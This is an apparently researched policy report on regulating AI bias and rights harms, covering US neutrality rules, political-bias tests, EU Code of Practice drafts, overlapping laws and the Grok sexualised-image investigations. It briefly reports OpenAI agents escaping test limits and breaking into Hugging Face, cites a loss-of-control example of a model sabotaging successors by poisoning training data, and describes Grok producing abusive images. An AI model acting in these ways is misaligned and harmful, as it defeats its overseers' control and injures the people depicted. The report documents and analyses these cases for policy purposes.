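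No agency is publicly known to have refused or ended a contract under the memo. The government did order all agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, but that order arose from a dispute over the Pentagon's demand to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that a federal judge later found the government's actions against Anthropic "illegal and baseless".

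### How developers measure political bias

Vought's example of a bias test uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask a model for one essay in favour of stricter gun laws and another in favour of looser ones, then compare them. If one essay is long and confident and the other is short and full of warnings, the model has treated the two sides differently.

Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, in *Measuring Political Bias in Claude*. The test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and one of Anthropic's own Claude models graded whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful. For even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic also measured how often the models refused and how often they acknowledged opposing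 arguments.

OpenAI had taken a different approach a month earlier, in *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs*. The company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative. A grading model scored each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another, and refusing without good reason. By this measure, GPT-5 was about 30% less biased than OpenAI's earlier models. The models were least objective when answering strongly charged liberal prompts.

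OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any sign of political bias. That figure is low partly because most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics. All the models tested are now out of date, and both companies used their own models as graders, so an agency would want to repeat the tests independently before relying on the results.

Any such test also depends on which topics someone chooses. Essays for and against a gun law make a fair pair, because people can disagree about gun laws without getting any facts wrong, but essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would penalise a model for being truthful. Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no model can be completely neutral, partly because people judge neutrality from their own positions, but that developers can approximate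 it, for instance by presenting several reasonable views. If they are right, an agency can sensibly ask which of two models is more even-handed on a given set of topics, but not whether a model is neutral.

Born and colleagues found the salary gap by varying the person a request was about. Neither company's test would detect it, because both varied only the politics of the request. A model could therefore score 100% for even-handedness and still recommend lower pay for women.

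### Objections and replies

Critics of the GSA's clause complain mainly about its vagueness. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that bias was a "significant problem" and that the government should test for it. But McSherry did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and feared that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors whose content they disliked. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" to the removal of the principles from most of the clause, and thought the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, "both technically and contractually".

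Supporters can reply that some vagueness is deliberate, since Trump told the budget office to avoid being too prescriptive and to allow for technical limitations. An exact federal definition of neutrality would probably be worse, because it would have to list acceptable answers on abortion or immigration. But a vaguer rule leaves more to the judgment of the official who applies it, who works for an elected president.

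This raises a concern about speech. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that an administration could interpret even the softened clause broadly to "advance a certain political agenda", though it now had less room to do so. A vendor that depends on federal contracts might change its model without being asked. One defense is that the government is choosing a product for its own use, and vendors may sell whatever they like to everyone else. A vendor could also use a system prompt to adjust only the agency's version. That works for tone and emphasis, but habits that come from training are harder to keep separate, so the public might well end up with the government's preferences too.

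The third objection is that the order could discourage work on fairness. Trump complained that DEI puts "preferred outcomes" ahead of truth, and listed unconscious bias among the concepts that should not be built into a model. Retraining a model to suggest equal salaries would change its outputs to reach a preferred outcome, so a cautious lawyer might advise against it. The best reply is that Trump also listed discrimination by race or sex as a fault. Making a model ignore an irrelevant fact about a candidate is very different from making it misrepresent history. The Energy Department requires tests for demographic bias under the same order, so it evidently saw no contradiction. Those tests give developers selling to the department more reason to look for the salary gap than they had before.

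Defenders of the memo can also describe it as mainly a transparency rule. Agencies ask vendors for documents, but vendors do not have to hand over their model weights. There is no pass mark, and a model may have a slant if the vendor discloses it. On this view, an agency learns how a vendor shaped its model and then decides whether to buy it, as it would with any other product. This description fits the minimum disclosures very well but the Energy Department's clause badly, because under that clause a vendor promises how its model will behave and can lose money if the model behaves otherwise.

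## Do harms to rights belong on the same list as catastrophes?

The US government keeps bias and weapons under separate rules, and the British government leaves bias to bodies other than AISI. The EU puts both through one process. The first two drafts of its Code required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, just as they required it to assess whether its model could help someone build a weapon. The third draft made the discrimination assessment optional. Civil society groups and politicians who had negotiated the AI Act protested, and the final text partly met their objections.

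### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the independent experts who led the drafting listed six systemic risks:

- cyber offence
- CBRN
- loss of control
- the use of models to automate AI research
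- persuasion and manipulation
- "large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies".

Privacy was in a separate group of risks that companies could choose to add. The drafters had not yet decided what to do about AI-generated sexual images of children, or of adults who had not consented, and asked participants for advice.

The European Commission's second draft, published the following month, merged automated AI research into loss of control and kept discrimination on the list. It gave the examples that many organisations might use a model to make important automated decisions, or that many developers might build products on it and so pass on an illegal pattern. The draft excluded deliberate misuse and lawful expression.

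A recruitment platform that proposed lower pay for women would have fitted both examples. Every signatory had to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk, so none could have dropped it by pointing out that small models have the same bias. A chat app that advises a woman to ask for lower pay less clearly breaks the law, so this use of the model might have fallen outside the category.

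The second draft also explained how the drafters chose their list. Some criteria concerned the nature of the harm: whether it happens quickly, sets off other harms, is hard to reverse, or allows a few people to do great damage. Others were practical: whether major international frameworks recognise the risk, whether developers can assess it, and whether anyone has shown how. Discrimination meets the practical criteria very well but fits those about the nature of the harm rather poorly.

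The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) took discrimination off the compulsory list in March 2025. That list has four "selected" risks, which the final Code calls "specified". Discrimination, the sexual images, and risks to privacy and freedom of expression went into an appendix of risks "for potential consideration". A company had to select one of these only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities.

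The drafters said they had narrowed the list "to focus on risks that are specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. They accepted that some of the risks they had left out were serious, but thought them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". In the same draft they deleted the practical criteria, because these might change over time or depend on a company's circumstances. They did not connect that deletion with discrimination, but it removed the criteria that discrimination had best met.

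| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory, if illegal | Compulsory, if illegal | Optional | Companies must consider it but may drop it |
| Privacy | Optional | Companies must consider it | Optional | Companies must consider it but may drop it |
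| Sexual images of children or made without consent | Undecided | Companies must consider them | Optional | Companies must consider them but may drop them |

### The case for a short list

The drafters' main argument is legal. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that the "core component" of the Act's definition of systemic risk is the link to the most advanced capabilities. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. They asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

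Fairness also supports this reading, although the chairs did not say so. If discrimination counts as a systemic risk no matter how weak the model is, it is hard to explain why a dozen companies must assess it while hundreds of others, whose models may be just as biased, do not have to.

Industry lobbyists stressed that expertise is scarce. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, says that few outside experts can assess systemic risks in models and that companies have finite resources for managing risk. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, from the same register, warns that frequent reports would divert safety engineers to producing "redundant documentation".

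The lobbyists' argument against compulsory outside assessments and six-monthly reports also applies to listing discrimination as a risk, though they did not mention discrimination when making it. A signatory must assess each risk it identifies separately, so a company with ten risks on its list might pay less attention to the one that could kill millions of people.

Work on harms to rights would take effort away from catastrophes only if the same people did both, and a specialist in pathogens is of little use in a study of salary advice. The concern about limited staff is stronger for the AI Office, where a few dozen safety officials have to read the reports on every risk.

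Rights are also harder to fit into the tiers that companies use to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The third draft required tiers only for the four selected risks, after participants said that tiers might not suit the others. Its example for cyber offence was a model that could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state's hackers, for no more than human experts would cost. A tier like this describes what a model is able to do, so it is harder to write one for bias, which is not an ability of that kind.

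However, the drafters' example for loss of control was a model that sabotages later models by poisoning their training data, which is a behaviour and not just a capability. If a company can set a limit for sabotage, it can also set one for recommending different pay to identical candidates. The difficulty with tiers is a good reason to allow another kind of limit for discrimination, as the final Code does, but not to make the whole assessment optional.

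Including only measurable risks could also shorten the list more than the drafters wanted. In *Key Considerations*, the lobbyists asked them to include only risks that a developer can assess in the model itself. The lobbyists therefore wanted harmful manipulation removed as well, because they thought it depended heavily on the product built around a model, but the drafters kept it.

Another reason for a short list was the need to persuade companies to sign. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) reports that a participant in a March 2025 workshop spoke of reducing the requirements on companies so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovations. A demanding voluntary code achieves little if nobody signs it, but even with a short list, Meta refused to sign the final version.

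Some in the industry disliked the four selected risks. In *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face repeated concerns about them that it had raised over the first draft. It hoped regular updates to the Code would let companies focus on "more immediate concerns" instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead.

### The case for a longer list

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) had objected to the balance of the list even while discrimination was on it. In its comments on the first draft, CDT (2024) complained that the drafters had neglected "evidenced current risks to fundamental rights" in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". CDT's description of the risks to rights has held up better than its description of safety risks. Researchers keep finding biased advice in new models, but safety risks became less theoretical when OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test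 and broke into Hugging Face, less than two years after CDT's comments.

According to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (CDT, 2025), the drafters set two tests for a risk outside the selected four. The model had to be advanced enough for the rules to apply, and the risk had to come from whatever made the model advanced. CDT thought the first test should be enough, because many companies are likely to build on such a model, so it can amplify old risks as well as create new ones. CDT also cited the Act's recitals, which link systemic risk to a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

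CDT also pointed out that the Act requires developers to report serious incidents that infringe fundamental rights, and lets the Commission write its own rules if European standards bodies do not deal with those rights adequately. CDT found it "perplexing" that inadequate treatment of fundamental rights would be a ground for rejecting a standard but acceptable in the Code.

Legislators who had negotiated the Act made a related argument in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, which became public on 25 March 2025. They thought the drafters had confused the question of which models the rules cover with the question of which risks developers must assess. A model's capabilities or reach determines whether the rules apply, they argued, but its developer must then assess all its systemic risks, including those to rights. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues,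 one of whom had helped to write the Act as a parliamentary adviser, agreed, arguing that harm to rights can result simply from large numbers of people using a model.

The letter is good evidence of what the negotiators wanted, especially as they came from several parties, but weaker evidence of what they enacted. The Act's definition of the risk includes the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities", and the negotiators' later explanation of what they meant doesn't change that text.

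Article 51 of the Act better supports their reading. It lets the Commission apply the systemic-risk rules to a model whose impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced models, even if its developer used less computing power than the usual threshold. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues gave the example of DeepSeek's R1, which appeared to fall below the threshold but could still be designated by the Commission, partly because of its number of users. If only risks specific to frontier capabilities counted, the developer of a model designated for its reach might have nothing to assess beyond the four selected risks. It would be odd for lawmakers to regulate a model because of its reach without requiring its developer to assess the resulting harm.

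Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues also traced the recital on systemic risk to the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, which the G7 countries agreed on in 2023 as a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI. Developers who follow it commit to paying attention to harmful bias, discrimination and violations of privacy. Britain and the United States belong to the G7, so both had once endorsed a list of risks from advanced AI that included bias.

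The 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other groups were more concerned about the practical effects. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to Virkkunen, they objected that developers would choose risks from a list instead of investigating what their models might do. Outside assessors would examine only the chosen risks. A firm building a product on a developer's model might also be unable to get information about the other risks, because the developer could reply that it had not selected them.

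The groups quoted the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which listed biased outputs, privacy violations and sexual images made without consent among harms that were "already well established". Yoshua Bengio led that review and also chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code. The two documents can treat these harms differently without contradiction, because a scientific review can cover any harm for which there is evidence, whereas the Code's drafters had to work within a legal definition. But the review makes it hard to argue that harms to rights are too speculative to assess.

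CAIDP, which had taken part in three of the four working groups, warned that the third draft's requirements "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

### What the drafters conceded

In the final text, the drafters dropped the heading "for potential consideration" and required signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights, including privacy and freedom from discrimination. They also expanded the possible sources of systemic risk to include capabilities that could seriously infringe fundamental rights.

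They also partly accepted the argument about reach. The final list of considerations on the nature of a systemic risk includes how widely people use the model, which was not among the six in the third draft. But the link to high-impact capabilities remained essential, so a company can still exclude discrimination as a risk for the reason CDT had criticised.

### Large-scale discrimination as a test case

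Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe the final text as a compromise and criticise it for sidelining fundamental rights. They begin with finance, where regulators used the idea of systemic risk long before anyone applied it to AI. There it means the breakdown of a whole system, as when the failure of one bank brings down others. From definitions used in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, they derive four criteria:

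- **Scale and scope:** the harm affects a large part of the system.
- **Collective harm:** society loses more than the sum of what individuals lose.
- **Irreversibility:** people may be unable to undo the harm.
- **Complexity:** connections between parts of the system let a failure spread in ways that are hard to predict or contain.

None of these criteria depends on how advanced a model is. An old model could meet all four if enough institutions relied on it.

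Hacker and colleagues then apply the criteria to large-scale discrimination. A model that repeats the same bias across millions of interactions can affect substantial parts of a protected group, which satisfies the first criterion, though a single discriminatory answer does not qualify. The stereotypes the model reinforces influence employment, housing and credit, and the disadvantages compound for people who lose out in several of these areas. The researchers add that updating the model later would not undo the effects of systematic exclusion.

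The reasoning works well for scale and connections. Many recruitment firms could rely on one model, and a low starting salary may hold down later ones. It is less convincing on irreversibility. An employer can raise someone's pay and may compensate them for past years, whereas nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is spreading. The four criteria are a reason to assess both harms, but they do not show that the two are equally grave or deserve equal effort.

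The AI Act is a harder case because of the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which Hacker and colleagues say can be read in three ways.

| What the Act might require | Would discrimination qualify? | Difficulty with this reading |
|---|---|---|
| The whole category of risk arises only with the most advanced models | No, because older models discriminate too | It could also exclude hacking and weapons, since older models can give some help with these |
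| The level of risk is significantly higher with the most advanced models | Only if evidence shows such an increase | Someone has to compare models of different capability |
| The risk comes from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if others share it | Yes | The AI Office's guidelines assume that high-impact capabilities go beyond ordinary text generation |

Hacker and colleagues would like a more open rule but conclude that the second reading prevails. So they agree with the drafters that the law requires a link to frontier capability, but disagree with them about whether discrimination has that link.

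Hacker and colleagues think bias meets the EU's definition of systemic risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a model can be riskier than its predecessor even if its individual answers are no more biased. People use the most advanced models for a wider range of tasks and trust them more, so the same bias may do more damage. Hacker and colleagues also think bias affects the EU market, which is another part of the definition. Biased hiring keeps workers out of the jobs that suit them best, and biased credit scoring restricts people's access to capital.

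The argument about wider use is plausible but needs evidence. A recruitment firm that processes a million CVs may well prefer a small, cheap model, and Born and colleagues found the salary gap in a model of that kind. If most firms did the same, much of the harm from biased hiring would come from models that are not the most advanced. The argument is stronger for advice to individuals, since someone negotiating a salary may trust a very capable assistant more than a less capable one.

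Hacker and colleagues consider invented facts, or hallucinations, a systemic risk by their own criteria. But they find it difficult to fit hallucinations within the Act's definition, because studies show that advanced models tend to make fewer false statements than older ones.

They would solve the problem by amending the Act. Lawmakers would define systemic risk by the harm and decide separately which companies have to assess it. They could still restrict the duty to the largest models, perhaps to spare small companies or concentrate enforcement, without implying that other models are harmless. This would answer the question of fairness, because the limit would openly be a practical one. It would also deal with what Hacker and colleagues call the "moving target problem". At present, a model can stop counting as one of the most advanced because competitors have overtaken it, even if just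 as many people use it as before.

### Does bias grow with capability?

On the second reading, whether a company may drop discrimination as a risk depends largely on how more and less advanced models compare. CDT relied on a 2024 study of prejudice against African American English, in which larger models understood the dialect better than smaller ones but were also more prejudiced against it. This was a useful warning against assuming that models with a better understanding of people will treat them better. But the models tested are now several generations old, so the results can't show how current models behave.

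Hacker and colleagues reviewed research on whether larger models are less biased and found mixed results. Developers have reduced some explicit biases in larger models by training them on feedback from people or other models. A large comparison from 2024 found that bias varied with the model and the context, and that larger models were not necessarily fairer. Other research suggests that implicit bias increased with size in Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT models.

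Tests for explicit bias can miss implicit bias. A model shows explicit bias if it says, when asked, that women are worse negotiators, and implicit bias if it gives different advice to two candidates who differ only in name. Reviewers can see explicit bias in a single answer and train the model to avoid it, but implicit bias appears only when someone compares many answers. Hacker and colleagues cite "Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations", a 2025 paper by Xuechunzi Bai and others. A company that tested only with direct questions could honestly report that its models were becoming fairer while their advice still differed between men and women.

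The 2026 salary study found implicit bias in all four models, so progress in AI has evidently not removed it, but the study can't establish a trend. The link with capability is much clearer for hacking. In CAISI's tests, leading American models built far more successful attacks than GLM-5.2.

On this evidence, greater capability does not cure bias, but nobody has shown that it generally makes bias worse. A company that looked only at how biased its models' answers are could drop discrimination from the list in good faith. The argument for keeping it has to rest on how many people use advanced models and how much they trust them. Companies have much better data on both than outside researchers do.

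### Do developers assess rights when they can choose?

CDT predicted in March 2025 that the assessment of risks to rights would "likely fall through the cracks". It thought the third draft actively discouraged companies from looking for these risks, because they had to select one for assessment only if they also judged it specific to high-impact capabilities.

Companies' behaviour before the Code gives this prediction some support. The drafters had defended the third draft partly by saying that many companies already used similar safety frameworks. *Civil society's urgent warning* reviewed the frameworks they had cited, which came from nine companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It found that only one, which it did not name, set out to address human rights and child sexual abuse material in a meaningful way. It singled out Google and Meta for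 omitting bias and discrimination.

Critics of the Code conducted this review and decided what counted as "meaningful". The review covered safety frameworks that companies had written before the Code existed, mostly with extreme dangers in mind. A company may test for bias without mentioning it in its framework. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have published tests of political slant separately from their safety frameworks.

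A bad result on a bias test need not affect a model's release if the company publishes the test as ordinary research. But if the company identifies discrimination as a systemic risk under the Code, it must set a limit in advance and may not proceed if the model exceeds it. CDT considered this safeguard "crucial" for fundamental rights and regretted that the third draft guaranteed it only for the selected risks.

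The drafters made rights harder to ignore in the final Code, but Hacker and colleagues are uncertain whether companies and the AI Office will consider discrimination in practice, because so much of the Code concentrates on the four specified risks. The duty to give outside evaluators special access to a model also applies only to the risks the company has identified.

The drafters made CDT's prediction harder for outsiders to test when they changed the rules on publication. The second draft required signatories to publish their frameworks and Model Reports, with sensitive parts removed. The third required publication only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, a condition that the drafters said fitted the Act better and kept in the final Code. A company can therefore drop discrimination from its list without the public learning that it did, or why.

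Researchers can test released models for bias, as Born and colleagues did, but they can't tell from the results whether the developer had looked for it. The AI Office receives the full reports. It could probably publish, without revealing trade secrets, how many signatories have identified any risk to fundamental rights beyond the four specified risks.

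## Do other laws cover what the frontier frameworks leave out?

When the Code's drafters made it optional to consider discrimination and privacy risks in their third draft, they argued that other laws dealt with these risks better. CDT quotes them as citing the AI Act's rules on AI systems, the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Kyle made a similar claim for Britain in the letter about AISI's new name, but he cited two government programmes and no law.

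There is a good case that other laws cover much of what the frontier frameworks leave out. General law applies to many cases that a framework for a dozen developers could never reach. For example, an employer who pays women less for the same work breaks the law whether the figure came from a frontier model, an old model or a spreadsheet. But writing the same duty into several laws also has drawbacks. Hacker and colleagues report that critics worry overlapping rules on systemic risk will lead to conflicting or duplicate assessments and may stifle innovation.

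But a law can cover a harm in different ways. The DSA Observatory's post *Platform Governance and Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (2026) distinguishes EU laws that prohibit conduct, laws that give victims a remedy and laws that require companies to anticipate harm. The Code belongs with the last group, because a signatory has to look for dangers before it releases a model. A law against discrimination by employers doesn't require an AI developer to look for anything. Testing the drafters' claim therefore means checking who has to look for the harm under each law, and when.

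### European rules on systems, data and platforms

The AI Act's high-risk rules come closest to covering the salary example, because recruitment is one of the high-risk uses. These rules apply to AI systems, meaning finished products such as a recruitment platform, whereas the Code applies to the models inside those products.

The provider of a high-risk system must examine its data for bias, but according to CDT this duty binds the model's developer only if the developer also provides the system. The provider must also manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying adequate technical information. CDT concluded that bias originating in the model would fall outside this duty, because redesigning the system is unlikely to change the underlying model.

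That conclusion goes a little too far. A recruitment firm could design its product to remove names and pronouns from CVs before the model processes them, or warn employers not to rely on the suggested salaries. But it can't do much about a bias it doesn't know exists, and the third draft did not require developers to tell product makers how they had checked their data for bias.

A general chat app that gives salary advice may not be a high-risk system. CDT points out that a product does not become high-risk just because it contains one of the most advanced models.

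The high-risk rules do not apply yet. When the drafters relied on them in March 2025, the rules for uses such as recruitment were due to apply in August 2026. Lawmakers have since postponed those rules to December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

The GDPR is already in force, but it is better suited to privacy than to bias. It requires companies to limit the personal data they use and sometimes to assess beforehand how using it could affect people. Whether it applies to a trained model, and not just to the training data, depends on whether the model counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, decided in 2024 that this needed case-by-case assessment, and left developers to choose among suggested safeguards.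 CDT wanted the Code to make those safeguards common practice. Even the strictest version of them would not necessarily stop a model from recommending lower pay for women.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the strongest of the drafters' examples. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content, harm to minors and public wellbeing, and effects on fundamental rights, public debate and elections. They must do so even if less advanced technology also causes these risks. Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does.

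In March 2025, CDT objected that the DSA would apply to a model's developer only if the developer also ran a very large platform or search engine that used the model. The European Commission has since designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, so OpenAI now meets that condition. OpenAI must consider the service's effects on fundamental rights, which seem to include biased advice to women, although there may be disputes about how far rules for search engines apply to answers that involve no search.

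The designation does not cover other companies' products built on OpenAI's models. A recruitment platform that uses the same model is a separate service, probably with far fewer than 45 million users. A developer whose own app has fewer users than that also has no such duty, however biased its model is.

The Digital Markets Act adds little, since it deals with the market power of large platforms and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

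### General law in Britain and the United States

In Britain, the Equality Act prohibits discrimination by employers and by businesses that serve the public. A woman whose employer offered her lower pay on an AI model's advice could bring a claim against the employer, but she would first have to discover what had happened. The Act might also apply to a company whose chat app gives women worse advice, because the app is a service to the public, but it does not require the company to test the app before release.

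Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can do little about bias. It enforces the Online Safety Act, which covers services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography. Ofcom (2026) said in February that a chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it may not cover all of its answers, and private salary advice is very different from the content Ofcom regulates.

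American civil rights law also focuses on the employer. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex. It can apply to a practice that puts one group at a disadvantage unintentionally, and an unintended effect is the most likely explanation of the salary gap. But in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give cases about unintended effects low priority.

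Workers can still sue, and sometimes they can sue a software company. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant's case proceed against Workday, which sells recruitment software, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. That argument would be harder to make against the developer of a model that Workday or a similar company had merely built on. Some states, including Colorado, have passed their own laws on AI in such decisions.

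US federal law is more specific about intimate images. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Both rules apply after an image is made, and the Act does not require developers to stop their models from making one.

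### The Grok images

A few months before the removal duty began, regulators faced such images on a very large scale. In late December 2025, the social media platform X introduced picture editing by Grok, a chatbot from xAI. Elon Musk controls both X and xAI. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, describe an "avalanche" of sexualised fake images of women and girls, which users created and shared directly on X.

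Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok altered photographs to show children undressed and in sexual positions, and that it produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Users needed only a photograph and a few words. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated the number of images from a sample, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

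Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, reminded xAI that the Online Safety Act includes a power to block services in Britain, according to NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. X then said it had taken steps to prevent such editing. Ofcom called this a "welcome development" on 15 January but kept the investigation open, as CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports.

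Other authorities followed quickly. French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok altogether, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps* lists the United States among the countries whose regulators had expressed concern or opened inquiries. California's attorney general began investigating xAI in mid-January.

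The main European and British investigations rely on different laws and do not all concern the same company.

| Authority | Opened in 2026 | Law | Company | What it is investigating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January | Online Safety Act | X | Whether X assessed the risk of illegal content, protected users from it and removed it quickly |
| European Commission | 26 January | DSA | X | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform |
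| UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | 3 February | Data protection law | X and xAI | Whether they used personal data lawfully in developing and running Grok, with suitable safeguards |

Existing law can impose a duty before release, at least on a platform. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the DSA requires platforms to send the Commission a special risk assessment before they deploy features with a critical impact on their risks. The Commission is examining whether X did so before it deployed Grok's functions, and is also looking at gender-based violence and harm to physical and mental wellbeing.

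X does not appear to have taken its risk assessments very seriously. Vergnolle found that none of its three annual risk reports assessed Grok. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread a low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, and that X had no right to leave it out. Seck and Maier think it very unlikely that X had assessed the new feature in good faith, given how many such images appeared.

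### What the investigations have achieved

X changed its service under pressure from Ofcom before Ofcom had made any ruling. For example, Ofcom found that some accounts could see pornography without an age check, and X corrected this immediately. The investigation uncovered that problem, but it was not directly related to the reports about Grok, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). In October Ofcom also disclosed new restrictions on Grok.

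It is less clear how well X's measures worked on the images themselves. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) cites Reuters findings that Grok was still generating sexualised images of people, even when users told it those people had not consented.

None of the three investigations in the table is known to have led to a penalty over the images. On 14 October Ofcom dropped the parts of its case about protecting children from harmful but legal content, to move faster on illegal content. It had not yet issued a provisional finding. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

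Blocking a service is harder than Kendall's reminder suggested. Ofcom has to ask a court, and it can do so only while the service is still in breach, according to *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Griffiths (2026) to a House of Lords committee. An interim order needs almost as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths, who directs Ofcom's work on online safety, suggested that the committee consider a new power to order urgent action without going to court.

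The European Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, more than ten months after it opened the case. It has fined X only once under the DSA, in late 2025, after a two-year investigation. That €120 million fine was for other matters, including misleading blue checkmarks on accounts. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that X is challenging the fine in court and that the US Justice Department has applied to support the company. Both would probably oppose a fine over Grok too.

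Even this slow process depends on somebody noticing the harm. The images were easy to find because users posted them publicly, and the people in them had reason to complain. But when a model gives a woman a low salary figure in a private chat, regulators have nothing to investigate.

### The same model outside X

People can also use Grok without X, through its own website and apps. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate this standalone service for creating illegal images, because the Online Safety Act generally does not cover images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet. The exceptions are pornography, which requires age checks, and images that users can share with each other on the service. Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks.

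The EU had much the same gap. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* reported that the DSA did not cover Grok's website and apps, so harmful functions remained available there as pressure on X increased. X's obligations as a platform therefore placed no general duty on xAI to make the model safer.

British criminal law applies wherever someone uses Grok. Since 6 February 2026, it has been illegal to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. That law is aimed mainly at the person who types the request.

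The ICO's investigation is the clearest exception, since it covers how xAI developed Grok as well as how the companies used it. Data protection law lets the ICO investigate a developer in this case because editing a photograph of a real person involves personal data. The same law would be much less useful against a model that gives biased advice about an invented candidate.

### What the frontier frameworks contributed

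The Code was relevant here because xAI had signed its safety chapter, which lists intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material among the examples that a company must consider. But Seck and Maier criticise the Code for letting the provider decide whether to assess them further. xAI's reports to the AI Office are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the company identified such images as a systemic risk or what it did about them.

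The AI Office could not have compelled any action at the time, because its enforcement powers began seven months after the images spread. The European Commission used the DSA instead, and the other investigations described above relied on online safety, data protection or criminal law.

The British and American testing bodies could do even less. AISI's criminal misuse team could study such images but not stop a release, and CAISI did not announce its agreement with xAI until May.

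A longer compulsory list might not have prevented the images. If the list had included such images, xAI would have had to test for them and set a limit before release, but it might have done both badly, and nobody could yet have fined it. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A company with so few safety staff could easily neglect a compulsory assessment too.

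### A ban written after the event

European politicians disagreed about whether the EU needed a new law on "nudification" tools, which make people in photographs appear naked. Digital Watch's *EU considers further action against Grok over AI nudification concerns* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that existing digital rules already let regulators respond to these tools. Veronika Cifrová Ostrihoňová, a Slovak member of the parliament, thought the EU needed to ban them.

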